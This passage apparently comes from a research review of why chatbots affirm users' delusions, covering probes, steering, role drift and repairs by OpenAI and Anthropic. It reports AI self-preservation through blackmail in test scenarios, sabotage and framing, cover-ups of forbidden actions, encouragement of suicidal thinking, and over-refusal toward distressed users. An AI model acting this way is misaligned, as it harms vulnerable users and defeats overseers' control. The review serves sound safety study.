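The claim in the paper's title also depends on the signal being present when the model agrees. Gemma-2-2B resisted most of the wrong answers, so an average over all its trials mainly reflects the ones where it resisted. Qwen3-8B is better evidence, despite its odd response to losing the heads. It always agreed, yet a probe trained on its activations to tell users' wrong answers from right ones scored 0.85 when tested on unrelated true and false statements. This means its activations contained information about truth that its agreement didn't reflect.

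Training can make a model agree less with wrong answers without removing its internal signal that they are wrong. When Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, agreement with wrong answers fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the overlap between the two sets of heads fell only from 79% to 71%. Pandey then trained two small models to disagree with mistaken users. Agreement fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, and probes detected the error about as well as before. In the earlier inequality, this training seems to have changed the threshold for acting more than the model's estimate of whether something was wrong.

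### Where the user's opinion takes effect

Two other studies describe the sequence of events differently. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion, and the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. For two of the models, the researchers then read off, at each layer, the answer the model would have given if it had stopped at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, no answer was ahead in the early layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the model began to favor the correct answer if the user had stated no opinion, and the user's answer if they had.

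The paper calls this an override of learned knowledge, and Pandey claims to extend it. But Wang and colleagues also write that, once the user has given an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". If so, there was no earlier preference to override. Pandey looked for such a preference in three models by comparing trials where the model resisted with trials where it agreed. In two small models, the difference peaked before the final layer and then shrank, but in Llama-3.1-70B it grew until the final layer. Even the early peak doesn't show that the correct answer was ever ahead in the trials where the model went on to agree.

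*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used patching to separate the point where a user's opinion starts to affect a model from the point where the model chooses an answer. It kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user's opinion was added to the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, before the model retrieved an answer at layer 17, and it biased that retrieval. A small set of early attention heads carried the opinion, and disabling them removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. In the two other models, from Mistral and Google, more heads carried the opinion.

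These heads had much the same effect when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. When the user only said "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads mattered. Several of them strongly represented the model's original, correct answer and appeared to suppress it. This is closer to noticing and yielding than what happens when the user supplies an opinion.

Chen and colleagues think that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness, not the user's opinion, because Pandey found them by comparing right opinions with wrong ones. This doesn't refute Pandey's claim that a truth signal exists. The results could both be right if a model carries a faint indication, well short of knowledge, that the user is wrong, while the user's opinion directs which answer it retrieves. Reading off answers at each layer would miss such an indication, because this method only detects information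 that is already in the form of an answer.

If the user's claim in the invented exchange that their family is poisoning them works like these stated opinions, it could steer the model towards what it has learned about people with dangerous relatives. Advice about psychosis might then never come up. The model would have misread the situation because it tends to adopt the user's view.

Wang and colleagues also found that claims of expertise barely affected agreement, but stating an opinion in the first person ("I believe") increased agreement by an average of 13.6% compared with stating it in the third person ("they believe"). This difference is relevant here because people describe their own delusions in the first person.

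### More than one kind of agreement

Trivia questions have correct answers, but a chatbot often can't check what a troubled user says. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether giving in on a fact looks the same inside a model as giving in on an opinion. They trained a probe on one kind and tried it on the other:

| Model | Trained on facts, tested on facts | Trained on facts, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on facts |
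|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Sycophancy about factual mistakes and sycophancy about contested beliefs are represented almost alike inside Gemma but largely separately inside Llama. In steering tests, a direction derived from one kind worked about as well on the other in Gemma but lost much of its effect in Llama. A monitor built on factual mistakes could therefore work for contested beliefs in one model and nearly fail in another.

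Pandey reports a sharper split. In five models, agreement on opinions involved many of the same attention heads as agreement on facts, but the heads' output pointed in an unrelated direction. Pandey tested an earlier generation of Gemma than Baez and colleagues did, and compared activations before the model replied rather than after it had given in or held firm, which may explain why their Gemma results appear to conflict. Either way, the signal that marks a trivia answer as wrong may not exist for a belief such as having a divine mission.

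Steering a model against sycophancy can also make it agree less with correct statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) had users state both sides of each topic to Llama-3-8B, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On seven topics, the model agreed with whatever the user said about 93% of the time. Steering towards disagreement cut this agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

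The model's activations differed between agreeing with a fact and agreeing to please, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan concludes that researchers can't always use the information they read from activations to control the model, at least with this simple method. For harmful beliefs, the side effect would be serious, because some users who say that a relative is hurting them are right, and a model pushed towards general disagreement would disagree with them too.

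Buchan got the 93% figure with a prompt that told the model to act as a friend having a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the same topics fell to 5%. The model's knowledge was the same under both prompts, so this result supports the explanation that instructions cause agreement, at least on matters of taste.

### Steering towards warmth

Most of these experiments used small models and harmless questions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older commercial chatbot from Anthropic, where the researchers work. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then calculated a direction in its activations for each emotion.

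Steering the model towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user said that their paintings predicted the future and they were afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, and advised the user to talk to someone about the anxiety. When strongly steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes. When steered away from "loving", it gave a blunter version of the original reply. When steered away from "calm", it swore and demanded, in capital letters, that the user see a psychiatrist at once.

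This is the most direct evidence here about a harmful belief, because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and it began to affirm a delusion. The result agrees with the earlier findings on warmth training. The word "loving" can be misleading, since more of this quality made the model protect the user less. The direction therefore doesn't represent functional concern.

The example is limited because the paper illustrates the effect on delusions with a single prompt and an artificial push, about a tenth of the typical size of the activations. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 was rarely badly sycophantic. However, the "loving" direction was also active in ordinary replies, most strongly in the supportive passages. When a user described messages from a dead grandfather, the direction's activity rose as the model affirmed the comfort the messages gave the user and fell as the model gently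 pushed back.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found signs that the model detects danger. They varied the dose in a message from a user who had taken a painkiller, felt great and wanted more. When the dose was dangerous, activity along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers, although the user sounded happy. Averaging scores from a word list can't explain this, since only one number in the message changed. In another conversation, where a user wrote nonsensically about data, an "afraid" direction became active as the model assessed whether the person was confused or unwell, and the "loving" direction followed as it planned a patient reply. In both cases, the activity came before the reply, but the paper doesn't report whether changing the activity would have altered the model's response to the danger.

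These findings don't show that Claude feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly leave that question aside, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that the evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state that stays with a character throughout a conversation and didn't find convincing evidence of one. The directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current passage. Functional concern is supposed to be stable, so a brief rise in activity along the "afraid" direction is poor evidence of it. However, a stable disposition could exist in the weights without producing constant activity.

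### Drifting out of the assistant role

A model can also stop behaving like the careful adviser its developer trained. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three downloadable models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the activations with those from the models' normal behaviour. The difference defined an axis with the ordinary assistant at one end. Steering away from that end made the models more likely to take on other identities. Strong steering often made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style, similar to that of chatbots in some reported delusional conversations.

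The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The user messages that caused drift included those that revealed emotional vulnerability and those that demanded the model reflect on its own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama-3.3-70B drifted and eventually encouraged suicidal thinking.

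To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor *τ* on the model's position along the axis:

*h*′ = *h* + max(*τ* − *h* · *v*, 0) × *v*

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1. The formula changes nothing while the model is above the floor, and otherwise moves it up to the floor. This reduced the harm in the conversation about suicide. The method also cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on standard tests. But that reduction was measured on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, so it is weak evidence of how many distressed users the floor would protect.

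Drift gives some support to more than one explanation. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of a model that slips between masks, which counts against functional concern. But a model that takes up the role of confidant or prophet has also misjudged what response is appropriate, so drift fits missing competence too. Distance from the assistant end of the axis isn't harmful in itself. In a separate test with assigned roles, position on the axis correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers to a later request, and the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant.

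Lu and colleagues also infer that a model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before, which complicates the idea that agreement builds up gradually. The latest message predicted the next reply's position fairly well, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation. It predicted the change from the previous reply poorly, accounting for about 10%. If the inference is right, one ordinary question might bring a drifting model back. But a user's latest message also reflects what the chatbot has already told them, and the study's 15-turn conversations are short compared with Allan Brooks's, which lasted three weeks.

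### From trivia questions to harmful beliefs

Together, these experiments make it plausible that a chatbot could register a problem and still agree. They also show that warmth, instructions and a change of role can each produce agreement in a model that is able to disagree. They don't show how often this happens when someone is deluded or suicidal. Recognizing the danger of stopping medication differs from spotting a wrong trivia answer, because the model has to combine the user's fear, the lack of any evidence of poisoning and the risks of stopping treatment. A small model with a reliable signal for "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" might have no signal for that combination, and a much larger model might have one that works differently.

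An experiment on the invented exchange could provide more direct evidence. Researchers would first build a probe for risk from pairs of conversations that are nearly identical except for one important fact, such as whether the user has stopped taking an antipsychotic or a vitamin. They would check that the probe outperforms averaged word lists. They would then run long conversations many times, separate the replies that affirmed the belief from those that protected the user, and compare the probe's readings from just before each reply began. They would also strengthen and weaken the risk signal to see whether the replies changed, using random directions of the same size as a control.

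The researchers would need one probe for danger from other people and another for danger from untreated illness. If a model represents it as true that the user's family is poisoning them, it may strongly represent danger from the family, and this could lead it to praise the user.

| Just before a harmful reply | What happens under steering | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Little sign of either danger | Strengthening the illness signal makes the reply protective | Missed danger |
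| Strong signal for danger from the family, weak signal for illness | Weakening the family signal or strengthening the illness signal makes the reply protective | Misread situation |
| Illness signal as strong as before protective replies | Pushing away from agreement or warmth makes the reply protective | Trained or instructed agreement |
| Illness signal as strong as before protective replies | Neither a stronger signal nor less pressure to agree produces a protective step | Missing concern, or not knowing how to respond |

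The researchers could separate the two possibilities in the last row by giving the model a detailed protocol for responding. They would also need to include safe users, novelists and people whose relative really is dangerous, to count false alarms. Developers are best placed to do this work because outsiders can't examine the activations of most commercial chatbots.

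## What each explanation implies for training, and how repairs have fared

A developer who wants a chatbot to stop praising the user with the poisoned pills has to decide what to change, and each explanation points to a different repair. Each repair could also produce evidence against the explanation behind it:

| Explanation | Repair | Result that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
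| Model does not recognise the risk | Examples that teach it which details are warning signs, mixed with harmless details that look similar | It now picks out the danger but affirms the belief as often as before |
| Model misreads the situation | Long, realistic conversations, including fiction that turns into sincere belief | It correctly tells deluded users from novelists late in a conversation but still affirms the belief |
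| Developers trained or told the model to agree | A reward that no longer favours agreement, or a rewritten system prompt | It keeps affirming the belief once nothing favours agreement |
| Concern is missing | Training on the reasons for protecting users, and on the character of someone who would | A narrow repair, such as better detection, is enough to protect users with unfamiliar beliefs who press for agreement |

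Missing concern is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because a failed attempt to instil concern might only mean that the training was poor. The success of a narrower repair would be better evidence. If improving only a model's ability to notice danger led it to protect users, it must already have been disposed to protect them.

### Helping the model notice

*AI Psychosis* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to repairing detection alone. The researchers scored how delusional the user's language was and had the chatbot take the current score into account in its replies. Delusional language then escalated substantially less over the conversation. This fits the explanation that chatbots miss the danger, although the score also gives the chatbot a hint that someone wants it to be careful. In the prompting trials by Aquilina and colleagues, models that assessed the user's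 delusion themselves improved much less than one would expect if detection were the whole problem.

OpenAI has added "safety summaries" to ChatGPT to help it detect risk that only becomes clear over time. They are much like the running summary that Peart and colleagues suggested for scattered warning signs. The summaries are for self-harm and harm to others, so they may not help with a user who has a delusion but shows no sign of either.

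### OpenAI's work with clinicians

OpenAI's largest published repair changed several things at once. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, and used them to train the model and measure its performance.

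OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of these guides became 65% to 80% less common. It also reported results from automated tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and from clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o:

| Area | Estimated fall in poor replies in real use | Replies that met the standard in automated tests, before and after | Fall in poor replies according to clinicians |
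|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The automated tests showed a much larger improvement than the clinicians' ratings. For psychosis and mania, the share of failing replies in the automated tests fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while clinicians found only 39% fewer poor replies. The automated tests compared the update with the August version of GPT-5, and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o was older and more sycophantic, one would expect the clinicians to have found the larger improvement. A likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI trained the model towards the same guides that the automated tests used for scoring. Clinicians also disagreed with one another fairly often, which could have made a real improvement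 harder to detect.

OpenAI gave the clinicians' results only as relative reductions, which don't show how common poor replies still are. A 39% reduction could mean that they fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 5% to about 3%. Steven Adler's general warning that AI companies tend to publish flattering findings applies here, since OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the standard and reported the results.

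OpenAI's update can't show which explanation was right. The company says it trained the model to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards professional care. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. If a clinician writes an ideal reply to a deluded user, training on that one reply teaches the model what to notice, what to prioritise and what tone to use.

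### A check on real conversations

*DelusionEval* offers a more independent test, though OpenAI and Google both helped to fund it. Moore and colleagues replayed real conversations from users who had been harmed to a range of models. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. This fall of about 69% is evidence of a large improvement, though it doesn't confirm OpenAI's exact figures.

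Some of this improvement reversed an earlier decline. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, had a rate of 32.3%. GPT-5.4's sycophancy rate, about 21%, was roughly the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. If the models had simply lacked the ability to handle delusions, they should have improved as they became more capable, but GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo. A change in what OpenAI rewarded explains this better than a lack of general ability does.

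GPT-5.4 also took more protective steps, discouraging self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, against 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. But a model can be less sycophantic without being more protective. The small Chinese model Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate of sycophancy, 9.9%, and one of the lowest rates of delusion-related behaviour, about 13%, yet it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of relevant replies. The missing-concern explanation predicts this result, although such a small model may not have known what to say.

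Long conversations remained a problem. OpenAI reported that its updated models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm that were chosen for their difficulty. In *DelusionEval*, however, longer histories increased delusion-related behaviour and led GPT-5.4 to discourage violence less often. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn to keep refusing dangerous requests after hundreds of messages and still gradually accept a user's account of reality.

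### Writing care into the rules

Companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave and use them in training. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. This resembles the repair for missing concern, because a model that has learned why a rule exists may be able to apply that reason in cases the rule doesn't cover.

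OpenAI gave a similar reason for revising its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec now has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on.

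This is closer to a professional's duty of care than to affection, and it doesn't require feeling. It covers part of functional concern, because a chatbot that attended to the user's circumstances would try to find out why they had stopped their medication. But it doesn't explicitly require a disposition that persists when the user disapproves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from earlier in 2026, says the company wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative, partly because it does not want to decide what is moral for everyone.

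In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the five values are still rules about how to act, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. He objects that OpenAI removed or reduced passages on kindness and loving humanity as though they were about style. If he is right, OpenAI is attempting a repair by specifying what a caring assistant does, while Anthropic is trying to produce an assistant that would do those things without being told.

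The new Model Spec does address agreement. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and tells it to consider how the user might respond if they had time to think or saw consequences they had overlooked. It also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. This advice works well for someone about to send an angry email, but less well for a person with a delusion, who may reflect for a week and still want the chatbot to agree about the poison. In such a case, the model has to rely mainly on the value of minimising harm.

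Publishing the new Model Spec doesn't show that models follow it. A useful check would be to repeat the conversation about Sarah and the weekend with models trained on it. Peart and colleagues raised the possibility that OpenAI's older guidelines contributed to GPT-5.5's poor results in that conversation. If so, models trained on the newer guidelines should do better.

### Training on reasons

The best evidence that reasons matter comes from a study of a different kind of misconduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from behaving badly in fictional workplace scenarios. In one, an AI system learns that the company plans to replace it, and it has found evidence of an employee's affair that it could use for blackmail. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

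The researchers took one older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and trained copies of it on different sets of examples:

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct in the scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice | Near zero |
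| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

The AI behaves well in every example behind the second and third rows. The two sets differ mainly in how much the AI reasons about why, and the rate fell much further with more reasoning. The result from the advice conversations is more surprising, because the AI in them faces no temptation of its own. They worked about as well as the largest set of test-like examples while using about 28 times less text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

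Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating it. The results support this, but the replies differed in quality as well as in the reasons they gave. When another copy of Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, it could also have made the replies clearer, more careful or more consistent, any of which might have helped.

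They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. Training on a large set of these cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. Many described ordinary, difficult conversations in which the AI set healthy boundaries and stayed calm. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution survived later training with rewards. This matters for sycophancy because a disposition to protect users would be of little use if the next round of preference training removed it.

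The study didn't include any deluded users. Blackmail is also easier to recognise as wrong than misplaced sympathy, because a model that blackmails someone can usually identify what it is doing. Training on reasons might therefore help a model act on dangers it detects without improving its ability to detect them.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct was tied to that character. This bears on long conversations with chatbots because users in reported delusional conversations often give the chatbot a new name and identity. The study did not test whether doing so weakens the effect of a model's training, but its result makes that plausible.

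Seven months later, another Anthropic team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

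These accounts agree about training on cases that resemble the test, which Kutasov and colleagues warn may "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". They disagree about how far character training spreads. Lindsey's broader view deserves some weight because it draws on how models behaved outside three families of scenarios. The safest reading is that training on reasons spreads further than training on actions, but not far enough for a developer to assume that it carries over to conversations with a person in psychosis.

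### Five models and one deluded user

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models treated the same deluded user. The user was Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man whom a researcher had played in a September 2025 conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant, then a current ChatGPT model. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation he could edit. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence.

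The team gave each model either the whole conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it, followed by a new message from Lee. The messages covered situations such as stopping psychiatric medication, hiding his beliefs from a clinician and cutting off his family. Raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion, and several protective ones, such as pointing Lee to outside help.

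| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

All five models are now old, but the last column is still important. A long delusional history raised GPT-4o's risk score from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it, but made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant more protective. Accumulated context therefore doesn't have to mislead a model, and it also contains more evidence that the user is unwell.

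The unsafe models seem to have failed for different reasons. GPT-4o was fairly cautious at the start and got worse as the story built up. Grok was already risky on the first message, scoring 1.65, and appeared to respond to the genre of what Lee wrote. It discouraged him from stopping medication when his message contained few signs of fantasy, but joined in when a message read like horror or science fiction. Grok seems to have misread those messages, and training on long conversations alone wouldn't fix that. Grok and Gemini were the two models that reasoned before answering, so a lack of reasoning can't explain why they did worse.

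Nicholls and colleagues conclude that reinforcing delusions is a "preventable alignment failure", and that developers should now have to match the safer models. The most persuasive evidence is that GPT-5.0 Instant helped to build Lee's delusion in September 2025, while GPT-5.2 Instant resisted the same material that December. OpenAI worked with clinicians in between. This isn't a clean before-and-after test, because GPT-5.0 was running inside ChatGPT and answered each message as it came, while GPT-5.2 received a finished transcript. But it shows that a general-purpose chatbot could avoid the failure in a conversation where its predecessor had not.

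The study used one invented user, and the researchers usually collected only one reply to each message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises it for testing only five models, using a loosely controlled script and not making the AI itself an object of the delusion. The last criticism seems overstated, since Anima's supposed consciousness is part of Lee's story. A more serious reason to qualify "preventable" is that every model in *DelusionEval* still showed some of the harmful behaviours. Developers can evidently prevent most of these replies, but no developer has been shown to prevent all of them.

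### Whether the fixes only hide symptoms

Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that companies would suppress the embarrassing behaviour while the drives behind it came out elsewhere. One example comes from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had been trained with the broader methods.

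GPT-4o's reply to Lee about his medication may be another example. Given the full history, GPT-4o told him to consult the doctor who prescribed it. But it also accepted that mood stabilisers were dulling his perception of the simulation, and suggested recording what he noticed without them. Nicholls and colleagues think the advice to see a doctor may reflect targeted safety training. If so, OpenAI had fixed the advice about medication but not the agreement with the delusion.

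Other fixes have worked more broadly than the forecast implies. GPT-5.2 Instant had low risk scores across messages about romance, family, medication and recruiting followers, which a patch for one famous kind of delusion would not produce. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the misbehaviour on a test the agents had not trained against and in longer simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, ordinary sycophancy is much easier to test than a delusion that builds over weeks, and the researchers chose failures that public tests already measured.

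So the forecast is accurate for narrow fixes but less so for broad ones. These studies offer little evidence on whether the repairs also help with delusions of persecution. Lee's messages all came from one man with one central delusion, and the people in *DelusionEval* had mostly developed beliefs about science, spirituality or AI.

### Overcorrection

A chatbot can also become too cautious. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that switched sensitive messages to a different model mid-chat. Users objected. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" and said that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked. Some of the anger at such changes comes from people who find the safer models cold, but making those models warmer would not resolve the separate complaint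 about being switched without warning.

OpenAI had encouraged some of the expectations it later disappointed. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes the October update as a shift away from an earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, training models for warmth made them less accurate, so it would be natural to expect that safer models have to be colder.

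The comparison of five models suggests otherwise. Nicholls and colleagues rated how intensely each reply expressed care, separately from whether it was safe, and GPT-4o was the least warm of the five. Both safe models were warmer, and they often used the relationship that Lee believed he had with the chatbot. For example, they took responsibility for earlier mistakes so that a change of direction wouldn't feel like a betrayal. However, the researchers tested GPT-4o's original May 2024 release, and the later versions that many users became attached to were more personal.

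Refusing to engage is a more harmful kind of coldness. In *DelusionEval*, 5.4% of all replies were refusals, compared with 13.6% in conversations selected because the original chatbot had validated feelings behind self-harm. Some of those refusals may have been appropriate, but someone who is refused just after disclosing suicidal feelings may feel dismissed and stop talking.

False alarms are harder to assess, because OpenAI published its improvements only for conversations that called for care. Those figures don't show how often the updated ChatGPT treats a novelist or a frightened but healthy user as unwell. OpenAI's later test of safety summaries is more reassuring, because users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. But an average over everyday chats could hide bad experiences among the few users the system wrongly flags, including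 people whose relatives really are dangerous.

Overcorrection could also spread to other subjects. Commenters on Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis: A shallow investigation* discuss the worry that a model which learns not to tell deluded users they are wrong might become evasive in general. It might then ask a researcher gentle questions about a flawed plan instead of pointing out the flaw. One commenter replies that any model trained on human feedback already learns to tailor its replies to the person. Even if that is true, the habit can still do harm, and developers should check for it by testing how the repaired model responds to ordinary mistakes.

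### Whether a successful repair identifies the cause

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did about equally well with Lee, but their developers had emphasised different things. Anthropic first used its training on reasons and character with Opus 4.5. OpenAI had recently trained ChatGPT's default model with clinicians' replies and detailed guides. Both companies also made other changes, so neither model is a pure test of one method. Still, if such different repairs can produce similar scores, we can't tell from a good score what was wrong beforehand.

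The earlier inequality, *w* × *p* × *H* > *a*, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a danger is severe (*H* = 10) but subtle (*p* = 0.2), and the model has *w* = 1 and *a* = 3. The model affirms the belief because *w* × *p* × *H* is 2, which is less than 3. A developer could fix this reply by doubling *p* (better detection), doubling *w* (more weight on the user's interests) or halving *a* (less tendency to agree).

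Two further tests would tell these repairs apart. In the first, the danger is obvious but mild (*p* = 1, *H* = 2). In the second, the danger is the same as in the original case, but the user pleads for agreement, which adds 0.8 to *a*.

| Repair | Severe, subtle danger | Mild, obvious danger | Severe, subtle danger with pleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Affirms (2 against 3) | Affirms (2 against 3) | Affirms (2 against 3.8) |
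| Better detection | Protects (4 against 3) | Affirms (2 against 3) | Protects (4 against 3.8) |
| More weight on the user's interests | Protects (4 against 3) | Protects (4 against 3) | Protects (4 against 3.8) |
| Less tendency to agree | Protects (2 against 1.5) | Protects (2 against 1.5) | Affirms (2 against 2.3) |

The numbers are invented, and strong enough pleading would defeat all three repairs. But the table shows why a single safety score is uninformative. Every repair passes in the first column, the situation most published tests examine. Better detection doesn't help when the model could already detect the danger. A model that has only become less agreeable still yields when the user applies new pressure.

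The same test can also mislead if a repair changes several quantities slightly. Training on clinicians' replies might raise *p* and *w* a little and lower *a* a little, and the model could then pass all three tests even though no single change would have been enough. A developer would need to train separate copies of the same model, one on warning signs, one with a reward that no longer favours agreement and one on reasons for protecting users, and then test them all on the same conversations. Kutasov and colleagues used this design to study blackmail, holding the starting model fixed and varying the examples. With Lee's conversation in place of the fictional company, it could show which kind of training a model that affirms delusions lacks.
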